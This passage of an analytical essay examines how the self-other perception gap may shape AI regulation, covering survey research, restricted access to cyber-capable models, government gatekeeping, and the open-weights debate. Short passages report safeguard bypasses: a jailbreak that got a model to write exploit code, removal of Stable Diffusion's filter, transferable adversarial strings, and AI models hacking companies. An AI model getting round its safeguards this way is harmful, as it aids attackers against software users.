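Vogler and colleagues also tested whether support for AI rules was strongest among people who thought deepfakes influenced both themselves and others. The main analysis found no significant effect, although such people might be expected to support rules because some, like Fu and Li's respondents, admit to being easily influenced. The effect appeared when the researchers didn't correct for the large share of women in the sample. An unplanned further analysis suggested that it might apply only to women, but the researchers say this finding needs replication.

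### Fear of misinformation and rules for platforms

Altay and Acerbi's surveys concern an earlier step, from doubting others to fearing misinformation. They asked about 300 people each in Britain and the United States how well they, their friends and family, and people in general could identify misinformation. Respondents who rated their own ability further above that of others tended to think misinformation was more dangerous (r = .28 in Britain and .30 in the United States).

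The gap's correlation with perceived danger could come almost entirely from doubts about strangers. Low confidence in people in general correlated with perceived danger at .26 and .30, about as strongly as the gap did. Confidence in oneself correlated less strongly, at .14 and .16, and low confidence in friends and family did not correlate significantly. So people seem to fear misinformation mainly because of what they think it does to strangers.

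In a second pair of surveys, Altay and Acerbi found that people who were more afraid of misinformation were also more willing to like and share alarming headlines about it. This may help spread the fear, but the researchers didn't ask respondents whether they wanted new rules.

In surveys about social media, whether people who presume more harm to others also support restrictions depends partly on who would enforce the rules. Riedl, Whipple and Wallace (2021), in *Antecedents of support for social media content moderation and platform regulation*, surveyed 1,022 American internet users in 2019. People who thought social media content harmed others more were more supportive of platforms moderating it. Presumed influence on others did not significantly predict support for government regulation, although opposition to censorship and trust in platforms did. The two results aren't perfectly comparable,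 because the researchers paired moderation with the effects of content, and government regulation with the effects of platforms as a whole.

*Social media regulation, third-person effect, and public views* (Chung and Wihbey, 2024) draws on national surveys conducted in the United States, Britain, South Korea and Mexico in 2021. Presumed influence on oneself and on others both helped predict support for regulation, but their roles differed between government rules and moderation by the platforms. According to Vogler and colleagues' account of the results, presumed influence on others was related to support for both in the United States, Britain and South Korea.

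Support for restrictions may also depend on which "others" people have in mind. In *Regulating the Other Side*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 1,739 Americans about warning labels on AI-generated political disinformation. Among Republicans, the strongest predictor of support for restricting such disinformation was how much they thought the labels influenced people on the other side. Democrats who thought the labels influenced them more were less supportive. These findings concern beliefs about the warnings, not the disinformation, so they can't show how gullible people think their opponents are. But they give reason to doubt that one question about "other people" captures what drives support.

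### Self-confidence and opposition to regulation

People who doubt others don't always want more regulation. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I see a double-edged sword*, surveyed 1,004 Americans about ChatGPT. Respondents thought they could use it more critically, ethically and efficiently than others. The larger the gap they saw between themselves and others, the less they supported government regulation of ChatGPT and the more they supported teaching people to use it.

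Because this gap includes using ChatGPT ethically, it has more to do with trusting people not to misuse a tool than with their resistance to persuasion. A plausible explanation is that regulation would restrict the respondent too. Someone who trusts herself with ChatGPT may see little benefit in a rule that limits her own use, while lessons for everyone else require nothing of her. Another possibility is that people who like ChatGPT both rate their skills highly and oppose regulation, without either attitude causing the other.

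The gap combines confidence in oneself with doubts about others, and the result could also come from only one of these beliefs. If confidence in oneself lowers support for regulation, a larger gap will go with less support even if doubts about others have no effect or raise support slightly. The gap in ability was related to how much respondents *thought* they knew about ChatGPT, but not to how much they actually knew. Their opposition to regulation may therefore come partly from overestimating their own skills.

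An earlier American study of fake news, Jang and Kim (2018), partly supports the preference for teaching. According to Vogler and colleagues, it found that a larger gap was associated with more support for media literacy programmes, but not for regulation by governments or platforms.

### Correlation, cause and who has to obey

Each of these surveys took its measurements at a single point in time, so none can establish what caused what. Someone who already wants a ban may cite other people's vulnerability because it is a more respectable reason than dislike.

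People's support for censorship seems to come partly from their own dislike of the content, as well as from a low opinion of everyone else. *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others* (2023) reports two American surveys about media content involving sex, alcohol and violence. In the second, with 727 adults, people who thought the content harmed others more were more likely to support censoring it. But when the question was about offence, how much the content offended the respondents themselves predicted their support. In Guo and Johnson's *Third-Person Effect and Hate Speech Censorship on Facebook*, students who thought hate speech affected them more were also more supportive of censoring it.

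To separate cause from effect, researchers could tell a random half of participants how well the public resists a persuasive chatbot, tell the other half how well people like them resist it, and then ask both groups what rules they want. If correcting beliefs about the public changed support for restrictions but correcting beliefs about oneself did not, the feeling of being an exception would matter less than Davison's hypothesis suggests.

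The existing surveys also cover only the public and students. An official's doubts might have more effect than a voter's, since she can turn them into a rule, or less, if lawyers, colleagues and published evidence constrain her.

It also matters whom the rule applies to. The Swiss and Korean surveys asked about bans and regulations that would apply to everyone, including the respondent. A person who feels immune to deepfakes but supports banning them accepts a restriction she thinks she doesn't need. An official who restricts a model but keeps her own access gives up nothing, so feeling immune could affect her decision much more than it affected the survey answers.

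## Deciding who may use restricted models

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The public had to wait nine months for the full version of GPT-2, but then anyone could use it. In 2026, developers and the US government began choosing who could use certain models, mostly those good at finding and exploiting *vulnerabilities*, the flaws in software that let attackers in. These decisions are about misuse rather than persuasion. We have no measurements of the self–other gap among the people who made them, so we can only ask whether their choices match what a gap would produce and whether something else explains them equally well.

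### Two ways of choosing users

On April 7 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in an operating system known for its security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it instead gave access to eleven named partners, among them Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use the model to find and repair flaws in their systems before attackers had a similar model.

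Anthropic picked these organisations itself. In June it added about 150 more, in over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This mainly tests how much an organisation needs access. A power company can pass because many people would suffer if someone broke into its systems, even if its staff are no more honest than anyone else's. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

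A self–other gap could still have influenced which organisations came to mind. Three of the eleven named partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so Anthropic already knew them well. Someone who trusts familiar people more than strangers would draw up a list like this, but so would someone who looked for the organisations whose software the most people depend on. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know which equally important organisations Anthropic turned down. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, which probably helped those that already had contacts there.

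OpenAI had started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. People who proved their identity could get models that refused less security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

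OpenAI offered its most permissive model, GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, only to security vendors, organisations and researchers that it had vetted. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that anyone who wanted the company's best security tools still had to fill in an extra application form, and someone at OpenAI then had to decide whether to approve it.

### Whether OpenAI adopted what it had criticised

Later in April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mocked Anthropic's approach. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him describing people who want control of AI for "just us, because we're the trustworthy people". He also compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then sells bomb shelters to selected customers.

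OpenAI restricted GPT‑5.4‑Cyber about a week before Altman criticised Anthropic's restriction, although a popular version of the story reverses the order. OpenAI added a narrower restriction afterwards, in May, when it offered GPT‑5.5‑Cyber only to defenders of critical infrastructure.

The two companies were also restricting different things. OpenAI said in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it had trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than the public model, GPT‑5.5. Anthropic was keeping its most capable model from everyone outside its programme. Altman could object to that without contradicting himself, even while restricting a more permissive version of a public model.

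His account of Anthropic's motives is nonetheless what the bias blind spot would predict. He attributed a rival's restriction to self-regard and marketing, while OpenAI attributed its own to safety. But he also had a commercial reason to belittle a competitor's product, so he might have said the same thing whatever he believed.

### What a check adds to a promise

Suppose that 1,000,000 people apply to use a restricted model, and 100 of them want it for crime. Every applicant promises to use it responsibly, so the gatekeeper can't use the promises to identify those 100. She knows only that one applicant in 10,000 is malicious.

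She then runs a check that catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 49,995 | 50,085 |
| Passed | 10 | 949,905 | 949,915 |
| All applicants | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

About one in 557 of the flagged applicants is malicious, so if she refuses them all, she turns away nearly 50,000 honest people to stop 90 malicious ones. The check is still useful, because only about one in 95,000 of those who pass is malicious, compared with one in 10,000 of all applicants. Whether that is worth the refusals depends on how much damage one malicious person could do with the model and how much the honest applicants lose without it.

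A gatekeeper who overestimates how likely other people are to misuse a model will trust the flags too much. If she believes that 10% of applicants are malicious, she will think that two in three flagged applicants are. She could discover her mistake by counting the flagged applicants, because at that rate the check would have flagged 135,000 people, not 50,085. But she would have to know the check's error rates, and most gatekeepers probably don't know theirs.

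She could also let flagged applicants submit more evidence. If this second check is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, the number of honest people refused will fall by 95%, to about 2,500, while the number of criminals admitted will rise from 10 to 19. This looks like a good trade for a tool that can do moderate harm, but it may not be for one that could shut down a power grid.

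Suppose she exempts her own colleagues from the check because she feels sure of them, and they are exactly as honest as the average applicant. Each colleague is then more than nine times as likely to be malicious as a stranger who has passed the check. Real companies do vet the people they hire, but any advantage those hires have comes from the vetting, not from her certainty.

### The government as gatekeeper

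On June 2 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, responsible for deciding, using classified tests, which models are good enough at hacking to need special treatment. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

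Ten days later the government resorted to compulsion anyway, under a different power. Anthropic had just released two versions of one model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, was for Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either version. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries.

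Nationality is a poor test of whether someone will misuse a model, because it lets in every American criminal and keeps out foreign engineers at the company that built the model. Export controls are rules about what foreigners may receive, so an official who uses them to stop a model quickly will end up with a rule about foreigners. This is a simpler explanation for the test than officials thinking of their own country as "us", though that might well lead them to the same choice. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of these controls on frontier models. Anthropic shut down access because the law required it to, so the shutdown is not evidence about whom Anthropic trusted.

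The order came after researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests, a problem that also arises when screening people.

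On June 26 the Commerce Secretary allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls four days later.

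If danger alone explained the government's decisions, equally dangerous models should have received similar treatment. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they did. While Mythos 5 was unavailable, OpenAI released an update of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber that scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, above Mythos 5's 83.8%. One test can't establish that two models are equally dangerous, and the officials were worried about a particular jailbreak. But Anthropic was in a long dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" in March after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That dispute might have made officials more suspicious of the company, although none of this reporting shows that it did.

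On June 26, OpenAI released its new model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, to only about 20 partners, whom the government had approved one by one, according to The Next Web (2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had agreed to this at the government's request and didn't think it should become the long-term default. The public got the model on July 9, after the administration approved a broad release (Quartz, 2026).

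By mid-July both companies also needed government approval for the lists of partners in their cybersecurity programmes, according to a CNBC report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

### A list that outsiders can't see

The White House finished its framework in August and decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reports that this kept the public from seeing which models the framework covers, its thresholds and who the trusted partners are. Only participating companies would get the details. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* nevertheless suggests that membership may be among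 the "hottest tickets in corporate America".

Officials have sensible reasons to keep some of this secret. A published threshold could help a developer train a model to score just below it, and a published list of partners would help spies choose targets. But secrecy also hides mistakes. If officials favour companies they know, or hold others to a stricter standard, nobody outside can detect it by comparing approved and rejected applicants.

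The officials have placed some limits on their own use of the models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework limits which employees can use a model during the 30-day review and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it. The executive order also mentions insider risk and conditions on how the government may use the models. We would expect these precautions from people who accept that one of their own might misuse a model. But the framework is unpublished, so the public can't tell how strict the conditions are or who enforces them.

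### The rules in December 2026

Anthropic's rules are now much more specific than they were in April. Since October, security workers have been able to apply for three levels of access, set out in the *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Who can apply | What applicants must show | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity, the security work they do, and basic account security | No default limit |
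| Red Team Access, for those who test defences by attacking them | Organisations | Also evidence of an established testing team, and stricter security, including background checks | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids | Organisations | Also authority to test such systems, and tasks the level below does not allow | Up to 25 |

Anthropic reviews every application for the highest level together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move to that level.

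All three levels include Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which the public can use with more safeguards. Anthropic's arrangement now resembles OpenAI's in May, in which the public gets the model and vetted users get fewer refusals. Altman's April complaint, whatever its merit then, applies less now.

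The new rules rely much less on promises. Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns applicants that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A criminal can lie on a form much more easily than get a testing firm accredited. But for some requirements, including background checks on staff, organisations still only have to attest that they comply.

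This kind of evidence also spreads the errors unevenly. In the screening example, the 49,995 honest people who failed the check could have been anyone. Here, the honest people who fail are more likely to be newcomers. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar credential must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with certificates. Individuals can get only the lowest level, however skilled they are. Anthropic may be right that established firms are safer on average, but that doesn't mean the people who fail are mostly dangerous.

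Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In June, the company had argued that the government should block models only through a legal process that is transparent, fair and clear. People may find it easier to see why someone else's discretion needs a check than why their own does. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Anthropic, because a government can stop a model for everyone, while a rejected customer can go to a competitor. But that option helps less when only a few companies have models this good.

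### Leaks from inside the trusted circle

A gatekeeper who thinks of danger as coming from strangers may examine applicants closely and neglect the people she has already approved. *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, a Just Security article about Mythos, mentions an incident that fits this worry, in which at least one group gained unauthorised access to the model through one of Anthropic's vendors. It would be rash to blame anyone's psychology, because the article doesn't say who they were or what they did, and companies that are very suspicious of their vendors also get hacked.

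The incident illustrates a problem with large circles of trusted partners. Suppose each partner has a 1% chance of leaking access in a given year, independently of the others. Every partner can truthfully say that it probably won't leak access. But the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 partners, roughly the number Anthropic had in April, and about 87% with 200, roughly the number it had in June. The 1% is invented, but whatever the real figure, the chance of a leak rises as partners are added, even if the newest are as careful as the first.

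Anthropic seems to have allowed for mistakes about who is trustworthy, since some of its current rules don't depend on getting that judgment right. They cap the number of users at the two higher levels, require organisations to replace their digital keys at least every seven days, and generally require that Anthropic can keep records of what approved users do.

### A head start or a concentration of power

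Supporters of restricted access argue mainly that defenders need time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers get equally capable models. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. By then, its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Once they repair one, no attacker can exploit it, even with a better model. Someone who thinks well of the public can therefore still want a hospital's software supplier to have Mythos before any attacker does.

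The benefit of the head start depends on repairs reaching people without access to the model. Just Security warns that organisations often install repairs weeks or months after a supplier publishes them, while an AI may be able to exploit a security flaw within minutes or hours of finding it. Schools, hospitals and utilities with old systems may have no repair to install, so the head start helps least where defences are weakest. When about 200 organisations had access, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need it.

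The article also discusses who ends up with power. Organisations that can't defend themselves may move to services run by the few large companies with early access. European governments have asked why a private American company is making decisions that affect their national security. Axios adds that selective access lets developers make money from dangerous abilities while keeping those abilities away from criminals. A developer could choose this policy out of either caution or commercial interest, so the choice is poor evidence of either motive.

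Giving the decision to the government doesn't satisfy critics. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that officials were building "a backdoor licensing regime" out of older powers. Roytburg and Nolan also quote Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who complains that the system has no consistent rules or public transparency. Others point out that without published criteria or appeals, a company has no legal recourse against an unfavorable decision. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that officials could choose partners in ways that punish companies in conflict with the administration, according to WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026).

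Altman objected when Anthropic chose the users, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had objections when the government chose them. These objections could reflect a self–other gap, in which each gatekeeper trusts itself and doubts the others. They could also reflect self-interest, because each had something to lose. Researchers could test for bias more directly by giving reviewers pairs of applications that differ only in how familiar the applicant is. If reviewers approved the familiar applicants more often, neither the law nor a real difference in risk could easily explain it.

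I think the case for a head start is good for some months if partners are chosen by how many people they protect. It weakens as other developers catch up, and it doesn't justify keeping the selection criteria secret.

### Restricting discoveries about cryptography

In late 2026 the argument spread from models to their discoveries. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of data protection methods that should withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the US standards.

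The dispute concerns other findings, still unpublished, about weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI had reported to the government. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), the NSA asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. On December 5 the companies replied publicly in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

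The case for briefly keeping a weakness secret resembles the case for Glasswing. Security researchers commonly tell a program's maintainers about a flaw before they tell the public. But while one company can often fix its own program, a weakness in a widely used encryption method means that everyone who relies on it has to switch to something else. They can't do that sensibly for long without knowing what is wrong.

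The people who keep the secret are also unusually hard to check. The NSA protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that others don't know about, though these reports don't show that this was its motive. The companies are asking the public to accept their judgement that there is no immediate threat, when very few outsiders have seen the evidence.

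The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If two American companies paused, she says, a third developer could still find the same weaknesses, and fewer people would be working on replacements.

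## The dispute over releasing model weights

Access to a model or a discovery stays restricted only while someone can refuse requests for it. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to refuse, so it has to make a single decision about everyone.

Each side of this dispute makes an assumption about who can be trusted. To make that assumption easier to see, the lists below set out the arguments as premises, with the premise about trust in italics.

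### The case for openness in 2023

In July 2023 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, replied to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it for a computer or a pen. If the law demands a guarantee, the public will get a limited service and a few companies will keep the full model.
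2. If AI becomes very powerful, whoever has the full model will have enormous power over everyone else. People who crave power will steal the weights, or work their way into the companies and the licensing board.
3. *Most people are not "Bad Guys", and they will use the models to create and to protect.*
4. A whole society with full access will find and counter threats better than a handful of employees.

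He concluded that governments should support open models and regulate harmful uses instead of the models themselves.

Howard trusts the public and distrusts the kind of person who ends up in charge. He accuses his opponents of "elite panic", a sociologists' term for elites' tendency to assume that ordinary people will behave badly in a disaster and must be controlled. This comes close to accusing them of a self–other gap. But the research on disasters doesn't carry over well. Decent behavior by most people is enough after an earthquake, but nearly everybody would have to behave decently if a model could help one person shut down a power grid.

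Howard also thought there was time. The best open models were then weaker than GPT-4, and he cited two forecasters who put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. This is less reassuring now that models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos exist.

More than 1,800 people, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, the journalist Maria Ressa and Yann LeCun of Meta, signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* the same year. They admitted that criminals can abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary technology. They held that public scrutiny makes technology safer than tight control by its owners does. They called openness "an antidote, not a poison" and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power.

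This argument depends less on faith in human nature than Howard's, because it requires only that some outsiders look for flaws and report them. It also supports a weaker conclusion, since one can want a great deal of outside scrutiny without wanting every model's weights on the internet. The signatories said they disagreed about how developers should release open models.

### Zuckerberg in 2024, 2025 and 2026

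Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has been the most powerful supporter of open weights, though not a consistent one. In a July 2024 letter, he argued that governments and large companies would use their computing power to check less sophisticated people who misused open models. Time quotes his condition, that everyone has "access to similar generations of models". Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, is also quoted in Time, objecting that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". Chaudhry expected the most authoritarian states to use models like Meta's Llama for their own purposes.

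A year later Zuckerberg was more guarded, writing that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that the company might be preparing to scale back its releases.

In August 2026 he swung back with a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. It is probably the fullest recent statement of the case for openness by anyone who runs a large developer:

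1. If a few people, companies or governments control superintelligence, or if it controls itself, everyone else will be worse off.
2. People's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to all of them.
3. *People and institutions with competing interests will keep each other in check, and society's defenders will have more computing power than its attackers.*

He concludes from this that companies should distribute superintelligence widely and that restricting open models would be a mistake. Meta released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, on the same day. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), it also promised to release the weights of a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

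Zuckerberg's argument is better than the 2024 version because it doesn't depend on anyone being good. He asks the reader to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had such a lawyer, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Zuckerberg thinks computer security would work the same way.

The court analogy is weakest on its most important point, the chance to respond. In court, each side hears and answers the other's case before the judge decides, but a hospital gets no such notice of an attack and may be unable to repair its old software in time. Zuckerberg supports his side with a real example, the company Hugging Face, which recently relied on open models while handling a security incident. But Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, so it was unusually well placed to do this.

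He is more cautious about biological and chemical weapons. He says there are few precedents to show how likely such attacks are, and that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". A company that offers a model as a service could do that within hours, but one that has released the weights could adjust only its next model.

Platformer objected that Zuckerberg's essay redefines AI safety as a matter of who holds power, when the more basic problem is whether anyone can control the systems. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg about openness, telling the Associated Press that open models help people protect themselves in a world of AI hacking. But he said that only Meta would benefit if everybody used its models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026).

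### The case for restriction

The most thorough early case against releasing everything came from a group led by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accepted that open source had done far more good than harm so far. Their argument was about models they expected soon:

1. Some of these models could help people cause extreme harm, such as building biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure.
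2. Releasing the weights of such a model would probably help attackers more than defenders.
3. Nobody can undo a release.
4. Staged releases, outside audits and special access for researchers can provide many of the benefits of openness with less risk.
5. *Developers, governments and the people they vet can hold the weights, and decide who else gets access, more safely than the public can.*

So developers should not open some highly capable models, at least at first.

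Most of the dispute is about whether release favours attackers. In ordinary software, openness usually favours defenders, because flaws are easy to find anyway and a repair normally fixes the problem and reaches users through automatic updates. Seger and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI. Deleting one line of code removed the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Researchers also used open models to find strings of characters that defeat safeguards, and the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Repairs to models also spread poorly, because people install software updates to make their programs work better, but a safety update to a model often removes something the user wanted.

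Zuckerberg would reply that defenders have more computing power. That helps when both sides are doing the same kind of work on a large scale, such as sending and filtering spam, but it helps less when an attacker needs only one success. Seger and colleagues estimated that a prompt to the largest Llama 2 model cost between 0.2 and 6 cents to run, and pointed out that someone attacking infrastructure might need to find just one critical vulnerability.

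The premise about trust is my reconstruction of what the argument needs, and Seger and colleagues are uneasy about it. They warn that developers flooded with requests may favour people they know, that a developer could pick a "friendly" auditor, and that governments may have to make audits compulsory. They also expected weights to leak often. Meta gave the first Llama model only to researchers it had approved case by case, but the weights were on the public internet within about a week.

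A more radical argument doesn't depend on trusting the gatekeepers at all. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded to Zuckerberg's 2026 essay by asking what made Meta think "they — or anyone" could control something exponentially smarter. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he pointed to at least three recent cases of AI models, including Meta's, hacking other companies. He wants governments to bring about a pause in advanced AI development. Howard's complaint about elites who trust only themselves doesn't apply here, since Aguirre would stop the elites too. But he would still have to trust governments to enforce the pause and not to continue development in secret.

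### How the same bias could serve either side

People who want restrictions are easy to accuse of the self–other gap, because they think they can handle the weights and the public can't, much like the censors Davison described. Some of them may well overrate the developers, auditors and officials who would keep access, particularly if those are their colleagues. The Llama leak and the later leak of access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors are fair warnings against this.

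Supporters of release can make the same mistake about a different group. Emad Mostaque, explaining why his company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion openly, said, "We trust people, and we trust the community". Trusting the community is different from trusting people in general. Seger and colleagues note that open-source communities are fairly uniform in wealth, culture, gender and geography, despite real efforts to include others. Someone who says the community will cope may be picturing skilled people much like himself. This could also be false consensus, as in the poll studies. An engineer who repairs her own systems the day a flaw becomes public may forget that a small-town water company won't repair its systems that quickly.

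Zuckerberg also makes an exception for his own company, which is one of the largest institutions in the world. He says no single person, himself included, should decide how to deploy superintelligence. But he writes that power will shift to large institutions if most of the other laboratories lead, and to individuals if Meta's principles lead.

Each side also suspects the other's motives. Howard observes that many of the people who wrote the white paper he opposed had connections to OpenAI and Google. One could reply that LeCun and several other signatories of Mozilla's statement worked for companies that released open models. Both observations are correct, but neither shows that an argument is wrong. The bias blind spot would lead people to notice only the observation about their opponents.

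All this is inference, but a researcher could test it by asking supporters of restriction how many approved organisations will leak a model within a year, and supporters of release how many hospitals will repair a published flaw within a month. The researcher could then compare the predictions with what happened. If each camp was too optimistic about the group it relies on, that would be much better evidence than anything in these essays.

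### Marginal risk

There is a way to make progress without settling who is more virtuous. *Marginal risk* is the harm a release adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools:

*marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it*

The number of would-be attackers is worth arguing about only if the model improves their chances of success. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a certain kind of attack. If 20 would succeed with or without the model, releasing it adds no successful attacks, and it would still add none if there were ten times as many attackers. If 20 would succeed without the model and 50 with it, the release adds 30. Any attacks that defenders prevent by using the same model should be subtracted from the number added.

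Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into six steps. An analyst should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily society could defend against it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, six were incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study may still be right, but that it doesn't establish on its own that open models add risk.

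They worked through two cases. They found that open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people. Before open models, one bot had already produced over 100,000 such images, but open models let people without special skills make them of a specific person on an ordinary laptop and remove any safeguards. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too.

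In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also used marginal risk in its report on open weights. It found too little evidence to justify restricting them at the time, and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the findings changed.

When Kapoor and colleagues gave a low estimate of the risk from hacking, they assumed, among other things, that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools for finding vulnerabilities. This was a safe assumption in 2024. By 2026, it held for the most capable models largely because Anthropic and OpenAI were using trusted access to preserve defenders' advantage. Publishing the weights of a model like Mythos on the day it was finished would have removed that advantage.

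Zuckerberg proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that officials can secure critical systems before the public gets access. Seger and colleagues say that a model too dangerous to open today may become safe to open once society is better prepared. So the two sides agree that some defenders should have the most capable models before everyone else does. They disagree about how long the head start should last and whether it should ever delay a release. Zuckerberg thinks even a month's delay could be harmful.

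Estimating marginal risk can't settle that disagreement by itself. As Kapoor and colleagues say, their framework doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the risks, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Even if a developer finds no added risk in its tests, users may later discover a kind of misuse it didn't test for.

### Chinese models and a moving baseline

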